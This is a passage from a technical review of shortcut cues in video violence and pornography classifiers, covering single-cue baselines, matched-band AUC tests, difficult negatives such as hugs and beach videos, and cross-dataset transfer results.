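| Overlap only (2 numbers) | 86.0% | 82.6% | 73.16% |
| Both (5 numbers) | 96.5% | 98.8% | 96.33% |

With all five numbers, the forest beats every deep network in the paper's comparison on RWF-2000 and Crowd Violence, and all but three on Hockey Fight. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) reports 95.25% on RWF-2000 for a large vision-language model, the best of the nine accuracies it lists. The forest gets 96.5%, a difference of five clips out of 400 in the test set. That difference could easily be chance, but the forest still does about as well with five numbers as the large vision-language model does.

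The velocity row is the true single-cue baseline. With two equal classes, representation bias cannot exceed 0.69, and for velocity on RWF-2000 it is

B = ln(0.91 / 0.5) = 0.60

Three statistics about the speed of people's joints score at least 0.56 on the 0-to-1 scale of *REPAIR*, which means they remove more than half of the uncertainty about whether an RWF-2000 clip is violent.

There are reasons for caution about these figures. The 96.5% is the best result from four types of classifier on the same test clips, and the two weakest reached 91.75%. For Hockey Fight and Crowd Violence, the researchers averaged results over five splits of each dataset. They did not test the method on any dataset it had not been trained on, so the results show how well the cues work within each dataset but not on new footage.

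"Velocity" also reflects things other than movement. The formula measures distance in pixels, so the same punch has about twice the velocity when the camera is half as far away. If OpenPose loses track of a person for one frame, the nearest matching joint may belong to someone across the room, which would produce a huge false velocity. Such errors may be more common in fights, because people grappling with each other are hard to tell apart. *Auditing Observation-Quality Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Person-Centered Motion* (2026) raises the general concern that measurements of how people move in surveillance footage depend on how reliably software detects and tracks them. Part of the 91% could therefore come from OpenPose's errors.

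Mittal and colleagues conclude that complicated deep networks are often unnecessary for violence datasets. But this may be due more to the datasets than to the nature of violence. A rule based on speed can reach 91% only if the dataset contains few slow assaults and few fast but harmless activities.

### The best cue differs between datasets

Using four of the datasets, Cheng and colleagues trained one version of the I3D network on ordinary frames and another on optical flow alone.

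| Dataset | Frames only | Flow only |
|---|---|---|
| Movies Fight | 100% | 100% |
| Hockey Fight | 98.5% | 84.0% |
| Crowd Violence | 86.67% | 88.89% |
| RWF-2000 | 85.75% | 75.5% |

On Hockey Fight, the frames are far more useful than the optical flow. This is probably because players move fast whether or not they are fighting, while a group of players holding on to each other looks distinctive even in a still picture.

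Cheng and colleagues write that most methods using optical flow do much worse on Crowd Violence, and they blame the camera movement, unstable lighting and poor image quality of its clips, which cause errors in the flow. Their own results do not support this well. The version of I3D that receives only flow does better on Crowd Violence than on Hockey Fight, while the version that receives only frames drops by almost 12 points. C3D, which also does not use flow, drops by 12 points. Crowd Violence seems to be harder for most networks, whatever their input. The results also do not show that flow is the better cue there. The flow-only version scores 88.89% and the frames-only version 86.67%, but these percentages fit a test set of 45 clips, in which case the difference is one clip.

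As in the audits of action datasets, how strong a cue appears depends on the tool used to measure it. On RWF-2000, I3D reaches 75.5% accuracy using movement in the form of optical flow, while a random forest reaches 91.0% using joint velocities. This is probably because the joint velocities come from OpenPose, which had already been trained on other data to find people, whereas I3D was trained from scratch on 1,600 clips.

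Movement is much less useful when the violence is more varied. *Detecting Violence in Video using Subclasses* (Li, Huo and colleagues, 2016) used 10,900 short clips from 199 films, released by the MediaEval benchmark in 2015. MediaEval defines violence as anything one would not let an eight-year-old see because of its physical violence, and fewer than 5% of the clips qualify. The researchers labelled the violent clips with ten subclasses, including fights, blood, weapons, death, someone aiming a gun and someone tied up. Several of these involve little or no movement.

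They compared how well image, audio and motion features ranked the clips, measured by average precision. A random ranking would score about 0.05 on the test clips. The best single image feature scored 0.213, and the best feature from the motion group scored 0.160. That motion feature is partly a static cue, since it describes the edges and shapes around moving points. The two features that describe only movement scored at most 0.122.

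The results of Li, Huo and colleagues support their abstract's claim that motion features are dispensable, but only for one version of the system. That version trained a separate classifier for each subclass, such as weapons or blood, and learned how to weight them. Image and audio features together scored 0.303, and adding all the motion features lowered the score to 0.279. In the version with a single "violence" classifier per feature, the best combination included motion features and scored 0.300, compared with 0.274 for images and audio alone.

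These scores are not directly comparable with the accuracies on RWF-2000, because the measure, the features and the share of violent clips differ. Still, they agree with Tirupattur's results on films. Joint velocity is nearly enough to classify the clips in datasets that consist mostly of fights, but movement features are weak on films, where violence takes many forms and many harmless scenes contain fast movement.

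Colour has had less testing. Among these experiments, only Tirupattur's blood classifier isolates it. Cheng and colleagues compared colour histograms only as a way to find similar clips, but a simple classifier trained on the same histograms could serve as a single-cue baseline, showing how well colour alone predicts the violence labels.

### Setting and background in UCF-Crime

The setting is a plausible shortcut in surveillance footage because each camera shows one unchanging scene. Liu and Ma (2019) studied this problem in *Exploring Background-bias for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*. Later work often assumes that the background misleads classifiers and tries to remove it without measuring how much it affects their predictions.

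In *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning*, for example, Etemadi Naeen, Mohammadzade and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) blurred everything in UCF-Crime videos except the people and a 30-pixel margin around them. They then trained a network to distinguish burglary, fighting, arson, explosions and normal activity. Its average accuracy was 92.41%, and they credit the blurring for much of its advantage over earlier systems. But they report no result for the same network without the blurring. The earlier systems also had different designs and used different parts of UCF-Crime, and several only had to distinguish normal from abnormal activity.

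Etemadi Naeen and colleagues' data split is another problem. Their test set has 3,500 clips, but UCF-Crime has only 1,900 videos, so many clips must share a source video. They describe a random split that preserves class proportions, but do not mention keeping clips from the same video together. If clips from one camera ended up in both the training and test sets, the network could have labelled test clips by matching their scenes to those in training clips. Blurring would make this harder but not impossible, because it leaves the overall layout and colours of a room intact.

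Senadeera and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the surroundings on RWF-2000. Before training, they cropped each video that showed more than one person to the area where people appear. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.5%, a difference of two clips out of 400. A network can evidently score well without the area outside the crop. However, a network trained on whole frames may still use that area, and the crop itself contains a good deal of background because one rectangle has to cover everyone's position throughout the clip.

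The training method common for UCF-Crime may add another bias. In multiple-instance learning, a network receives only one label for a long video and must learn which short snippets it applies to. *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a detector trained this way that responds to drastic movement but is less sensitive to the actual anomaly, a subtle act of vandalism. The paper attributes the problem to the choice of training examples. The snippets that such a detector confidently classifies as abnormal contain explosions and vandalism, but also the smoke and movement that tend to accompany them. The confidently normal ones include an empty crossroads and an old man standing in a room. Training on those examples teaches the network to treat movement as a sign of an anomaly.

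### Whether movement is a shortcut for fights

DIFEM is arguably not evidence of a shortcut, because fast movement and physical contact are part of what a fight is. A classifier that relied on compression traces, by contrast, would be using an accident of the dataset.

Fast movement is legitimate evidence of violence, but a detector can give it too much weight. Mittal and colleagues report that their method missed a violent clip in RWF-2000 because the people in it moved little, and flagged harmless clips of people walking because their long strides produced a high maximum velocity. In these clips, speed acted as a shortcut. Senadeera and colleagues describe a similar error by their deep network, which flagged a man who was throwing punches without fighting anyone. This error is harder to interpret, because the network may have responded to fast movement, or it may have recognised the punches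 correctly but missed that nobody was being hit.

How much these errors matter depends on the rule the classifier enforces. Speed and contact may be good enough cues for an alarm that alerts a guard to brawls. A platform's rule against violence also has to cover strangling, threats with a weapon and the abuse of someone who is tied up, while allowing sport, dancing and play-fighting. RWF-2000 contains too few clips of these kinds to lower the score of a classifier that relies on speed. AIRTLab, a smaller dataset of acted scenes, was designed to include quick but harmless contact such as hugs.

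A single-cue baseline therefore provides a reference point for judging other scores, but it cannot show whether movement is a legitimate cue. If three velocity statistics give 91% accuracy on RWF-2000, a network's score of 91% is no evidence that it can recognise a fight. Only the clips that the velocity baseline misclassifies can provide that evidence, and the test set has just 36 of them.

By the published totals, CUE-Net made 24 errors (94% accuracy), so it must have correctly classified at least 12 of the 36 clips that velocity alone gets wrong. It must therefore use something other than the three velocity statistics, but this could be equally simple, since adding joint overlap corrects at least 22 of the 36. Comparing CUE-Net's errors with those of the five-number forest clip by clip would reveal more, because a network that only measures speed and contact should tend to fail on the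 same clips as the forest.

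## Comparing scores on clips matched for the suspected cue

The easiest test of a finished classifier compares its scores on clips that have different labels, such as violent and acceptable, but the same amount of the suspected cue. The cue therefore cannot separate the two groups. For a harm classifier the cue might be motion energy, and for an AI-generated-video detector it might be the file's bitrate. The test requires no retraining or access to the network, only each test clip's score, its label and a measurement of the cue.

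### Bands of equal movement

The simplest way to make this comparison is to sort the test clips by the suspected cue, divide them into bands, and compute the AUC and false-positive rate within each band.

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 violent clips, 800 of them with a lot of movement, and 1,000 acceptable clips, 200 of them with a lot of movement. A classifier that flags high-motion clips and nothing else is right about 800 violent clips and 800 acceptable ones, so its accuracy is 80%. To get its AUC, pair every violent clip with every acceptable one:

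| Violent clip | Acceptable clip | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High motion | High motion | 160,000 | 50% |
| Low motion | Low motion | 160,000 | 50% |
| High motion | Low motion | 640,000 | 100% |
| Low motion | High motion | 40,000 | 0% |

AUC = (80,000 + 80,000 + 640,000 + 0) / 1,000,000 = 0.80

Within each band the AUC is 0.50, because the classifier gives every clip in the band the same score. Its overall advantage over chance comes entirely from pairs of clips that differ in movement. The overall false-positive rate of 20% combines a rate of 100% in the high-motion band with 0% in the low-motion band.

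Now suppose that a platform runs this classifier on 100,000 uploads, of which 1% are violent. As before, 80% of the violent clips have a lot of movement, but so do 30% of the acceptable ones. The classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 violent clips and 29,700 of the 99,000 acceptable ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

800 / (800 + 29,700) = 2.6%

Most of this drop in precision occurs because violence is rare, not because of the shortcut. If only 20% of acceptable uploads had a lot of movement, as in the test set, there would still be 19,800 false alarms and a precision of 3.9%. Low precision after launch is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. The shortcut does cause the extra 9,900 false alarms, which could not have been predicted from the overall false-positive rate.

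Both measures are necessary within each band, because a classifier can rank clips perfectly there and still rely too much on movement. Imagine one that computes

score = 0.1 + 0.5 × (1 if high motion) + 0.3 × (1 if violent)

Violent clips always outscore acceptable clips from the same band, so the AUC within each band is 1.00. But acceptable high-motion clips score 0.6 and violent low-motion clips score 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier makes the same decisions as the one that only detects movement.

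### Matched pairs, regression and worst-group accuracy

The researcher can also try to pair each violent clip with an acceptable clip that has nearly the same motion energy, instead of using bands, and then count how often the violent one scores higher. This avoids arbitrary band edges and makes it possible to match on several cues at once, such as movement, resolution and length. In the example, however, only 200 pairs are possible in each band, which leaves 1,200 of the 2,000 clips unmatched. The result describes only the matched clips, which may be unusual examples of their class.

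Regression keeps all the clips. It fits the formula

score = a + b × cue + c × label

so that b estimates how much the score changes with the cue among clips with the same label, and c how much it changes with the label among clips with the same cue. For the movement-only classifier, leaving out the cue gives c = 0.6, which looks like a good sign. With the cue included, b = 1 and c = 0. The formula assumes that the cue has a straight-line effect of the same size on violent and acceptable clips. If movement raised the scores of acceptable clips only, b would average this effect with the absence of one in violent clips, unless the researcher added a term for the combination.

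Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group when clips are split by both cue and label, which gives four groups here. The 32.2% on Waterbirds is a worst-group accuracy. The measure depends on the threshold and assumes that the groups were chosen well. It also tends to be too low when groups are small, because the lowest score is partly due to chance. For example, if each of the four groups held 25 clips, a classifier that is 80% accurate on every kind of clip would have a worst-group accuracy of about 72% on average.

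The table shows these measures for the two classifiers above and for a third that flags 80% of violent clips and 20% of acceptable ones regardless of movement. All three have 80% accuracy on the test set.

| Classifier | Overall AUC | AUC within each band | False positives, high / low motion | b and c | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 100% / 0% | 1.0 and 0 | 0% |
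| Movement and violence | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% / 0% | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0% |
| Unaffected by movement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% / 20% | 0 and 0.6 | 80% |

### Why real bands are less tidy

Errors in measuring the cue make a classifier look better than it is. If the measurement puts 10% of the clips in the example into the wrong band, the movement-only classifier's AUC within each band rises from 0.50 to 0.64. Wide bands have a similar effect, because the clips inside them still differ in movement. The AUC of the measured cue itself should be close to 0.5 within each band. Checking this detects bands that are too wide, but not measurement errors.

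The average over a clip can be the wrong measurement. If a minute-long clip contains a three-second assault, its average motion energy mostly reflects the other 57 seconds. *DVD* (2025) criticises most violence datasets for labelling whole videos even when they contain both violent and non-violent events, and introduces a dataset of 500 videos with a label for every frame. Frame-level labels would allow comparing violent and calm moments from the same video, which usually share a camera and often a setting.

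Bands can also be nearly empty on one side. For a classifier that ranks clips at random, the standard error of the AUC in a band with n₁ violent and n₂ acceptable clips is about

√[ (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂) ]

With 72 violent clips and 8 acceptable ones this is 0.11, so a useless classifier could easily score between 0.3 and 0.7. This problem gets worse the better a cue predicts the labels. The three velocity statistics from DIFEM misclassify only 36 of the 400 test clips in RWF-2000. If half of those are acceptable clips, each one changes the false-positive rate among them by more than five percentage points. Real Life Violence Situations may be no better, because few of its everyday activities would fall in a high-motion band. *A lightweight convolutional neural network architecture for violence detection in video sequences* gives walking, playing, singing and eating as examples.

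Matching clips on the suspected cue does not control for unmeasured cues. If the violent clips in the high-motion band are shaky phone footage and the acceptable ones are televised sport, a classifier that only detects camera shake will have a high AUC in that band.

A poor result is also ambiguous. Violent clips with little movement show threats, strangling or the last seconds of a beating, which may be harder to recognise than other violence, even for a classifier that ignores movement.

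A value of b above zero also doesn't prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, because movement is legitimate evidence of a fight. In the example's test set, the odds that a clip is violent are 16 times higher with a lot of movement than without, but among the uploads they are only 9.3 times higher. A classifier that has no better evidence about a clip should therefore respond to movement less strongly than the test set suggests. Whether or not the reliance is reasonable, a false-positive rate several times higher in one band than in another shows whose harmless clips are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

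### Hugs and high fives

Deliberately collecting the missing clips solves the problem of empty bands. *A novel multi-scale violence and public gathering dataset* does this for crowds by classifying public events separately by crowd size and level of violence. The best-documented attempt for movement is the AIRTLab dataset, which Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues (2020) describe in *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos*. It contains 350 acted clips, 230 violent and 120 non-violent. Groups of two to four amateur actors performed all the scenes in the same room, and two cameras filmed each scene, so the clips show 175 distinct scenes.

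The team chose the non-violent actions because their speed or resemblance to violence might cause false alarms. The annotations list 33 greetings, 16 hugs, 15 hand gestures, 10 jumps, 6 high fives, 3 handshakes and a walk. Some of these are not especially fast, and only measuring the clips could show whether they match the violent ones in movement. The violent actions include 14 gunshots and 13 chokings, which may involve little movement. All the clips were filmed in one room, so the setting cannot predict the label. However, 65 of the 208 violent actions involve a cane, a toy knife or a toy gun, so the presence of a weapon probably can.

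Sernani, Falcionelli and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for automatic violence detection*, trained and tested three networks on AIRTLab and on two older datasets. Two of them used C3D, a 3D convolutional network that had already learned to recognise sports. One passed C3D's output to a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, and the other to extra network layers. The third was a ConvLSTM, a network that processes frames in sequence, trained from scratch. Subtracting the published specificities from 100% gives these false-positive rates:

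| Network | AIRTLab | Hockey Fight | Crowd Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D with support vector machine | 5.9% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| C3D with extra layers | 8.9% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| ConvLSTM | 5.2% | 3.3% | 30.8% |

False alarms were between 1.6 and 2.8 times as common on AIRTLab as on Hockey Fight. The ten further networks in the comparison, which were built on image classifiers, all had higher false-alarm rates on AIRTLab too. Sernani and colleagues conclude that the hugs and claps cause false alarms, as intended, though they concede that the unequal class sizes may have contributed.

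The class sizes may explain a good deal, because about two thirds of the AIRTLab footage is violent and a network that leans towards "violent" is therefore right more often. Three of the ten further networks flagged everything. A network that leans this way should also miss less violence, and two of the three main networks missed less on AIRTLab than on Hockey Fight. C3D with extra layers missed 2.2% of violent footage on AIRTLab and 3.1% on Hockey Fight, and the ConvLSTM missed 1.7% and 3.6%. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, hardly differs between the two datasets. It ranges from 0.989 to 0.997 on AIRTLab and from 0.993 to 0.996 on Hockey Fight, and the ConvLSTM scored higher on AIRTLab. The high rate on Crowd Violence is not due to hugs either. Sernani and colleagues attribute it to training a network with 198 million parameters on too few clips.

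The AIRTLab figures are also likely to be too low. The researchers cut the clips into chunks of 16 frames, about half a second each, and divided the chunks at random between training and testing. An average clip yields ten chunks, so the training set included footage of nearly every test hug from a moment earlier or later. The networks had also trained on hugs labeled "non-violent", so the results do not measure how often a classifier trained on ordinary fight footage would flag a hug.

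Even the measured difference is easy to miss in overall scores. *Balancing Accuracy and Training Time in Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (Pajon, Serre and colleagues, 2023) gives results for C3D with extra layers on several datasets. Its accuracy was 95.6% on AIRTLab and 94.7% on 400 clips from RWF-2000, so AIRTLab looks easier.

Ordinary footage is a better guide than matched clips to how many false alarms an operator would face where it was filmed, but it shows little about hugs and play-fights if few of the videos contain any. *Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time* reports a test on 87 non-violent videos from street cameras in Andahuaylas, Peru. The detector raised one false alarm, for a person who fell while someone else tried to hold them up. That is a rate of 1.1%, although with so few videos the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

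### Beaches and wrestling

The corresponding cue for pornography is bare skin. *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* (2016) surveys the older detectors, many of which relied on skin colour. One by Jones and Rehg, for example, used a decision tree with measurements such as the percentage of skin-coloured pixels and the number of connected patches of skin. Such detectors tend to flag swimwear and sport, and they cannot handle greyscale images. The variety of human skin colours also makes the measurement unreliable. This affects banding too, because a skin detector that works less well on dark skin would put clips of dark-skinned people in the wrong band more often.

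Valle, de Avila and colleagues (2011), in *Content-Based Filtering for Video Sharing Social Networks*, built a dataset to test this cue. The dataset, now known as NPDI or NPDI 800, has 400 pornographic videos and 400 acceptable ones. Half of the acceptable videos are "easy", chosen at random from general video sites. The other half are "difficult" and come from searches for terms such as "beach", "wrestling" and "swimming".

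The researchers' best detector described each shot by local patterns of movement, without using colour, and classified the video by a vote across its shots. It caught 91.3% of the pornographic videos and flagged 7.5% of the acceptable ones. PornSeer Pro, a commercial program that looked for body parts and sexual acts in single frames, caught 65.1% and flagged 12.5%. Adding colour to the movement detector did not significantly improve its results.

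These rates cover easy and difficult videos together, so they do not show how much skin raises the number of false alarms, but they do set an upper limit. A rate of 7.5% is 30 of the 400 acceptable videos, so the detector flagged at most 15% of the 200 difficult videos, even if all 30 false alarms were among them. For PornSeer Pro the limit is 25%. The difference in false alarm rates between difficult and easy videos could be anything from zero to those figures, or the easy videos could even have the higher rate. The most persistent false alarms were videos of breastfeeding, children being bathed and beaches, which suggests that skin or something related to it still played a part. But Valle and colleagues note that these videos had only one or two shots each, so a single wrong vote could decide the outcome.

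Five years later, *A Mid-level Video Representation based on Binary Descriptors* compared four methods on the same videos. The methods had false-positive rates between 8.0% and 9.2%, again for both halves together. The errors of the paper's own method again included breastfeeding, bathing and beach scenes. Publishing a separate rate for each half would require no new footage or training.

Image collections with finer labels make the comparison easier. Akyon and Temizel list AIIA-PID4, which has separate labels for "bikini", "skin", "non-skin" and "porn", and LSPD, which separates "sexy" from "normal" and "porn". With AIIA-PID4, a researcher can compare a classifier's false-positive rate on bikini pictures with its rate on non-skin pictures.

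NPDI also contains the opposite case, pornography with little visible skin. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020) describes a test on 6,000 images from the database and shows some from the pornography class with no exposed skin. These would help identify a classifier that only detects skin. However, some may be clothed moments from pornographic videos, and a classifier that labels those as non-pornographic would be correct.

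Balancing NPDI for skin left differences in video and shot length. Based on the published totals, pornographic videos last 8.6 minutes on average, easy ones 3.5 and difficult ones 2.6. The average shot lasts about 33 seconds in the pornographic videos, 6 in the easy ones and 9 in the difficult ones. The beach and wrestling videos test whether a classifier depends on skin, but a classifier that responded to long shots could pass that test without recognising anything sexual.

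## Testing violence classifiers on datasets they were not trained on

A transfer test can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, whereas comparing clips with equal movement controls only for movement. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then test it on held-out clips from that dataset and on clips from a different one. In Movies Fight, for example, a clip's source predicts its label. That difference between sources should not predict the labels in another team's footage, so a classifier that relies on it will do well on held-out Movies Fight clips and badly on the other team's clips.

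*Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) trains networks on each of three violence datasets alone, on each pair, and on all three together. It tests each network on held-out clips from the datasets it was trained on and on any dataset left out of training.

### Violence on a moving bus

For *Bus Violence*, Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues (2022) filmed ten actors inside a moving bus with three cameras. They cut the footage into 1,400 clips of 16 to 48 frames, or about 0.6 to 1.9 seconds. In half of the clips, the actors fight, snatch something from a passenger, or kick or tear at the bus's equipment. In the other half, passengers only sit, stand or walk.

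The team used all of these clips for testing. They trained six networks on three other datasets: RWF-2000, Real Life Violence Situations (RLVS), and Surveillance Camera Fight (300 surveillance clips, half showing fights). They trained each network on each dataset separately, five times, with a different random choice of training clips each time. One version received colour frames and another received frame differences, which record the change in each pixel between successive frames and so leave out anything stationary.

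The table shows the average results for SlowFast, a network with one branch for appearance and another for fast movement.

| Training set | Input | Accuracy | AUC | False alarms | Missed violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance Camera Fight | Colour | 76.0% | 0.896 | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Surveillance Camera Fight | Frame difference | 76.0% | 0.896 | 3.6% | 44.5% |
| RLVS | Colour | 59.8% | 0.679 | 3.8% | 76.7% |
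| RLVS | Frame difference | 57.0% | 0.662 | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| RWF-2000 | Colour | 58.6% | 0.785 | 0.4% | 82.5% |
| RWF-2000 | Frame difference | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.3% | 87.8% |

Accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 76.0% across 36 versions, each a different combination of network, input and training set. Guessing gives 50%. The twelve versions trained on RWF-2000 flagged at most 2.8% of the acceptable clips but missed between 82.5% and 98.9% of the violent ones. Four of the twelve versions trained on RLVS flagged more than a quarter of the acceptable clips, although Ciampi and colleagues call the false-alarm rates very good in general.

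Part of the missed violence is a threshold problem. SlowFast trained on RWF-2000 classified only 58.6% of the clips correctly, although its AUC was 0.785. When the two classes are equally large, the best threshold gives an accuracy of at least

1 − √[ (1 − AUC) / 2 ]

which is 67% here. The violent bus clips mostly scored below a threshold that had suited the training footage. Finding a better threshold would require some labelled bus clips.

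The smallest training set gave the best transfer, so a larger dataset does not guarantee a more general classifier. The results also varied a lot between runs. For SlowFast trained on colour frames from Surveillance Camera Fight, the share of violence it missed had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the five runs, which differed only in the choice of training clips.

### Whether movement or setting explains the misses

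A classifier that responded to any change in the picture would have flagged many calm passengers, because scenery moves past the windows and the light changes. The networks trained on RWF-2000 rarely flagged them, which is evidence against a shortcut based on motion energy.

A shortcut based on how fast people move fits the results better. A network using it would give low scores to passengers who sit, stand or walk, and might also give low scores to a quick theft or someone tearing at a seat. The low number of false alarms is weak evidence that the networks recognised violence, because the acceptable clips contain no dancing, hugging or playful wrestling that could have misled a network that relied on speed.

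The static background is unlikely to be the main cause of the misses, though the networks could also have learned to associate violence with streets and not with vehicle interiors. The frame-difference versions received much less information about the stationary interior than the colour versions but did no better overall, with a higher AUC in 9 of the 18 comparisons and a lower one in the other 9. However, changes in light can make parts of the interior reappear in the frame differences.

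The four networks pretrained on Kinetics-400 had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.90, compared with 0.52 to 0.68 for the two that were not. Ciampi and colleagues attribute the higher AUCs to pretraining, but the networks also differ in design.

### Transfer from sport, films and acted scenes

Hasibuan, Dewi and Ichwan (2026), in *Performance Analysis of X3D-XS Architecture for Cross-Domain Real-World Violence Detection*, trained a small 3D convolutional network on Hockey Fight, Movies Fight and AIRTLab, and tested it on RLVS. Accuracy was between 49.5% and 61.2% when they trained on one dataset at a time, and 62.6% when they trained on all three. They emphasise that training on all three raised recall, the share of violent clips caught, to 94.28%.

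Training on the combined datasets also raised the number of false alarms. The published figures are consistent with a test on 206 clips, in which the network with combined training flagged 99 of 105 violent clips and 71 of 101 acceptable ones, a false-positive rate of 70%. The network trained only on hockey clips flagged 49 violent clips and 24 acceptable ones. Combined training therefore added only three correct answers, and the AUC went from 0.669 to 0.666, so the network flagged far more clips without getting better at telling violent ones from acceptable ones.

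Hasibuan and colleagues consider this a favourable kind of failure because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. But if 1% of a platform's uploads were violent, only about 1.3% of this classifier's flags would be correct. The paper also describes AIRTLab as real violence from surveillance cameras and other users' videos, but the violence is acted, so the dataset's poor transfer is not evidence about small sets of real footage.

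The network trained on Movies Fight flagged 97 of the violent clips and 96 of the acceptable ones. If it had used film footage as a shortcut for violence, it should have labeled most of the street fights and everyday scenes in RLVS acceptable. It may have learned some other shortcut, or it may have had too few training clips.

Haque, Nyeem and colleagues (2024), in *Generalising Violence Detection with a New Near-Real-World Violence Dataset*, trained networks on Hockey Fight, AIRTLab and their own Movie Clip dataset, and tested each network on all three. They measured how well each network transferred by the proportion of accuracy it lost:

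δ = (α − α′) / α

where α is the accuracy on held-out clips from the training dataset and α′ the accuracy on another dataset. Networks trained on Movie Clip had the lowest average loss, so Haque and colleagues conclude that their dataset improves generalisation.

Their results do not support this. The network that used the image model VGG16 and was trained on Movie Clip scored 66.0% on AIRTLab, a loss of only 11%. But its other scores show that it flagged every AIRTLab test clip as violent, which is correct for 66% of them. The measure also favours Movie Clip because the network scored only 74.4% on that dataset, and so had less accuracy to lose.

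*Overcoming Domain Shift in Violence Detection with Contrastive Consistency Learning* (Xia, Tan and Zhang, 2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction, to hockey and films. Five ordinary networks trained on RLVS or RWF-2000 scored between 67.4% and 74.9% on Hockey Fight and between 68.0% and 76.0% on Movies Fight.

The next table gives selected results, with colour input for the bus tests. A dash means there is no matching figure.

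| Study and network | Training set | Test set | In-dataset accuracy | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciampi and colleagues, ConvLSTM | RWF-2000 | Bus Violence | 77.0% | 51.1% |
| Ciampi, SlowFast | Surveillance Camera Fight | Bus Violence | – | 76.0% |
| Hasibuan and colleagues, X3D-XS | Hockey Fight | RLVS | – | 61.2% |
| Hasibuan, X3D-XS | AIRTLab | RLVS | – | 60.2% |
| Hasibuan, X3D-XS | Movies Fight | RLVS | – | 49.5% |
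| Hasibuan, X3D-XS | All three | RLVS | – | 62.6% |
| Haque and colleagues, VGG16 | Hockey Fight | Movie Clip | 94.0% | 45.9% |
| Haque, VGG16 | Hockey Fight | AIRTLab | 94.0% | 73.6% |
| Haque, VGG16 | AIRTLab | Hockey Fight | 88.7% | 46.0% |
| Xia and colleagues, SCTF | RLVS | Hockey Fight | – | 74.1% |
| Xia, SCTF | RWF-2000 | Hockey Fight | – | 73.5% |

The 77.0% comes from a results list by Senadeera and colleagues and is for a separately trained network of the same type. Haque and colleagues provide the most complete comparison, because they tested the same trained networks both on the datasets they were trained on and on others. The fall from 94.0% to 45.9% is too large to be chance, but it is not enough on its own to identify the cause.

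### Other causes of a drop

Researchers call any systematic difference between training and test data a domain shift. Several kinds can lower the score of a violence classifier:

- **The cue changes its meaning.** The share of fast-moving clips that are violent differs between the datasets, so a classifier that relies on speed makes more errors. This is the failure of a shortcut.
- **The same event looks different.** A punch is blurred, dark, far away, half hidden or acted. A classifier that does look for punches may miss it.
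- **The labels change their meaning.** One team labels vandalism as violence and another labels only fights. A classifier that learned the first team's rule perfectly will make errors by the second team's.

Bus Violence has shorter clips than the five-second ones in RWF-2000, and its cameras have unusual angles. Its violence is acted, and its violent class includes damage to equipment and theft. Ciampi and colleagues suggest lighting, environment, camera angles and low image quality as probable causes. They could test some of this by scoring the existing clips separately for each camera, because the three cameras filmed at different resolutions and each supplied similar numbers of violent and acceptable clips. The scores would show how much the camera matters when the bus, the actors and the definition of violence stay the same.

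Xia and colleagues' results suggest that poor image quality alone can greatly reduce accuracy. They also trained and tested their five networks on the same dataset, but added artificial rain, fog, darkness or obstructions to the test clips. After training on hockey clips, SCTF, the most accurate network in most of these tests, scored between 75.5% and 76.3% on damaged hockey clips, whereas networks in other studies have reached about 98% on ordinary ones. SCTF's accuracy on damaged clips was only slightly higher than the 74.1% it scored on undamaged hockey clips after training on a different dataset, RLVS.

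Xia and colleagues then added a training method that keeps a network's predictions consistent when part of a clip is covered, its brightness changes or frames from other clips are mixed in. Transfer accuracy rose by 5.1 to 9.2 percentage points on Hockey Fight and by 5.0 to 12.0 on Movies Fight. Some of the original drop in accuracy may therefore have come from sensitivity to changes like these. But the method also groups clips with similar features and learns from unlabelled clips, so the gain cannot be attributed to robustness alone.

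Matching the camera angle does not remove the problem either. *GTA-Crime* (2025) presents shootings and stabbings simulated in a video game, with environments and viewpoints similar to those in UCF-Crime, but warns that models trained on such footage often do poorly on real video. A more controlled approach keeps the event the same and changes the place. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a collection filmed from the wearer's point of view, shows people preparing food in several countries, with different walls, layouts and lighting. A violence dataset built this way would test the effect of the setting more directly than footage of actors on a bus does.

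Definitions of violence are harder to match. In *DVD*, which has a label for every frame, annotators counted a short pause in a fight as violent if the people stayed in an aggressive position, and they included a few extra frames before and after each event. A classifier that recognised only blows would lose accuracy on those frames even if it identified every blow correctly. The paper claims that models trained on DVD transfer well to other datasets, but gives no transfer scores.

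Detectors of unusual events in surveillance footage face the same difficulty, because what counts as unusual depends on the dataset. In *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), the best method reached an AUC of only 0.56 when trained on UCF-Crime and tested on ShanghaiTech, and the same when the datasets were swapped. *RefineVAD* (2025) reports a smaller drop for a detector trained on UCF-Crime and tested on XD-Violence, a large collection of violent videos from varied sources. Its average precision was 77.6%, compared with 88.7% after training on XD-Violence itself. The score rose to 87.5% when the researchers kept the component that represents crime categories as trained on UCF-Crime and retrained only the rest. The categories learned from UCF-Crime were evidently still useful on XD-Violence, and most of the drop came from other parts of the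 detector.

### Shortcuts that survive the transfer

A transfer test can only reveal cues that lose their predictive value on the new dataset. For example, a classifier that detects only fast motion may score well on both RWF-2000 and RLVS because the non-violent clips in both show mostly calm activities.

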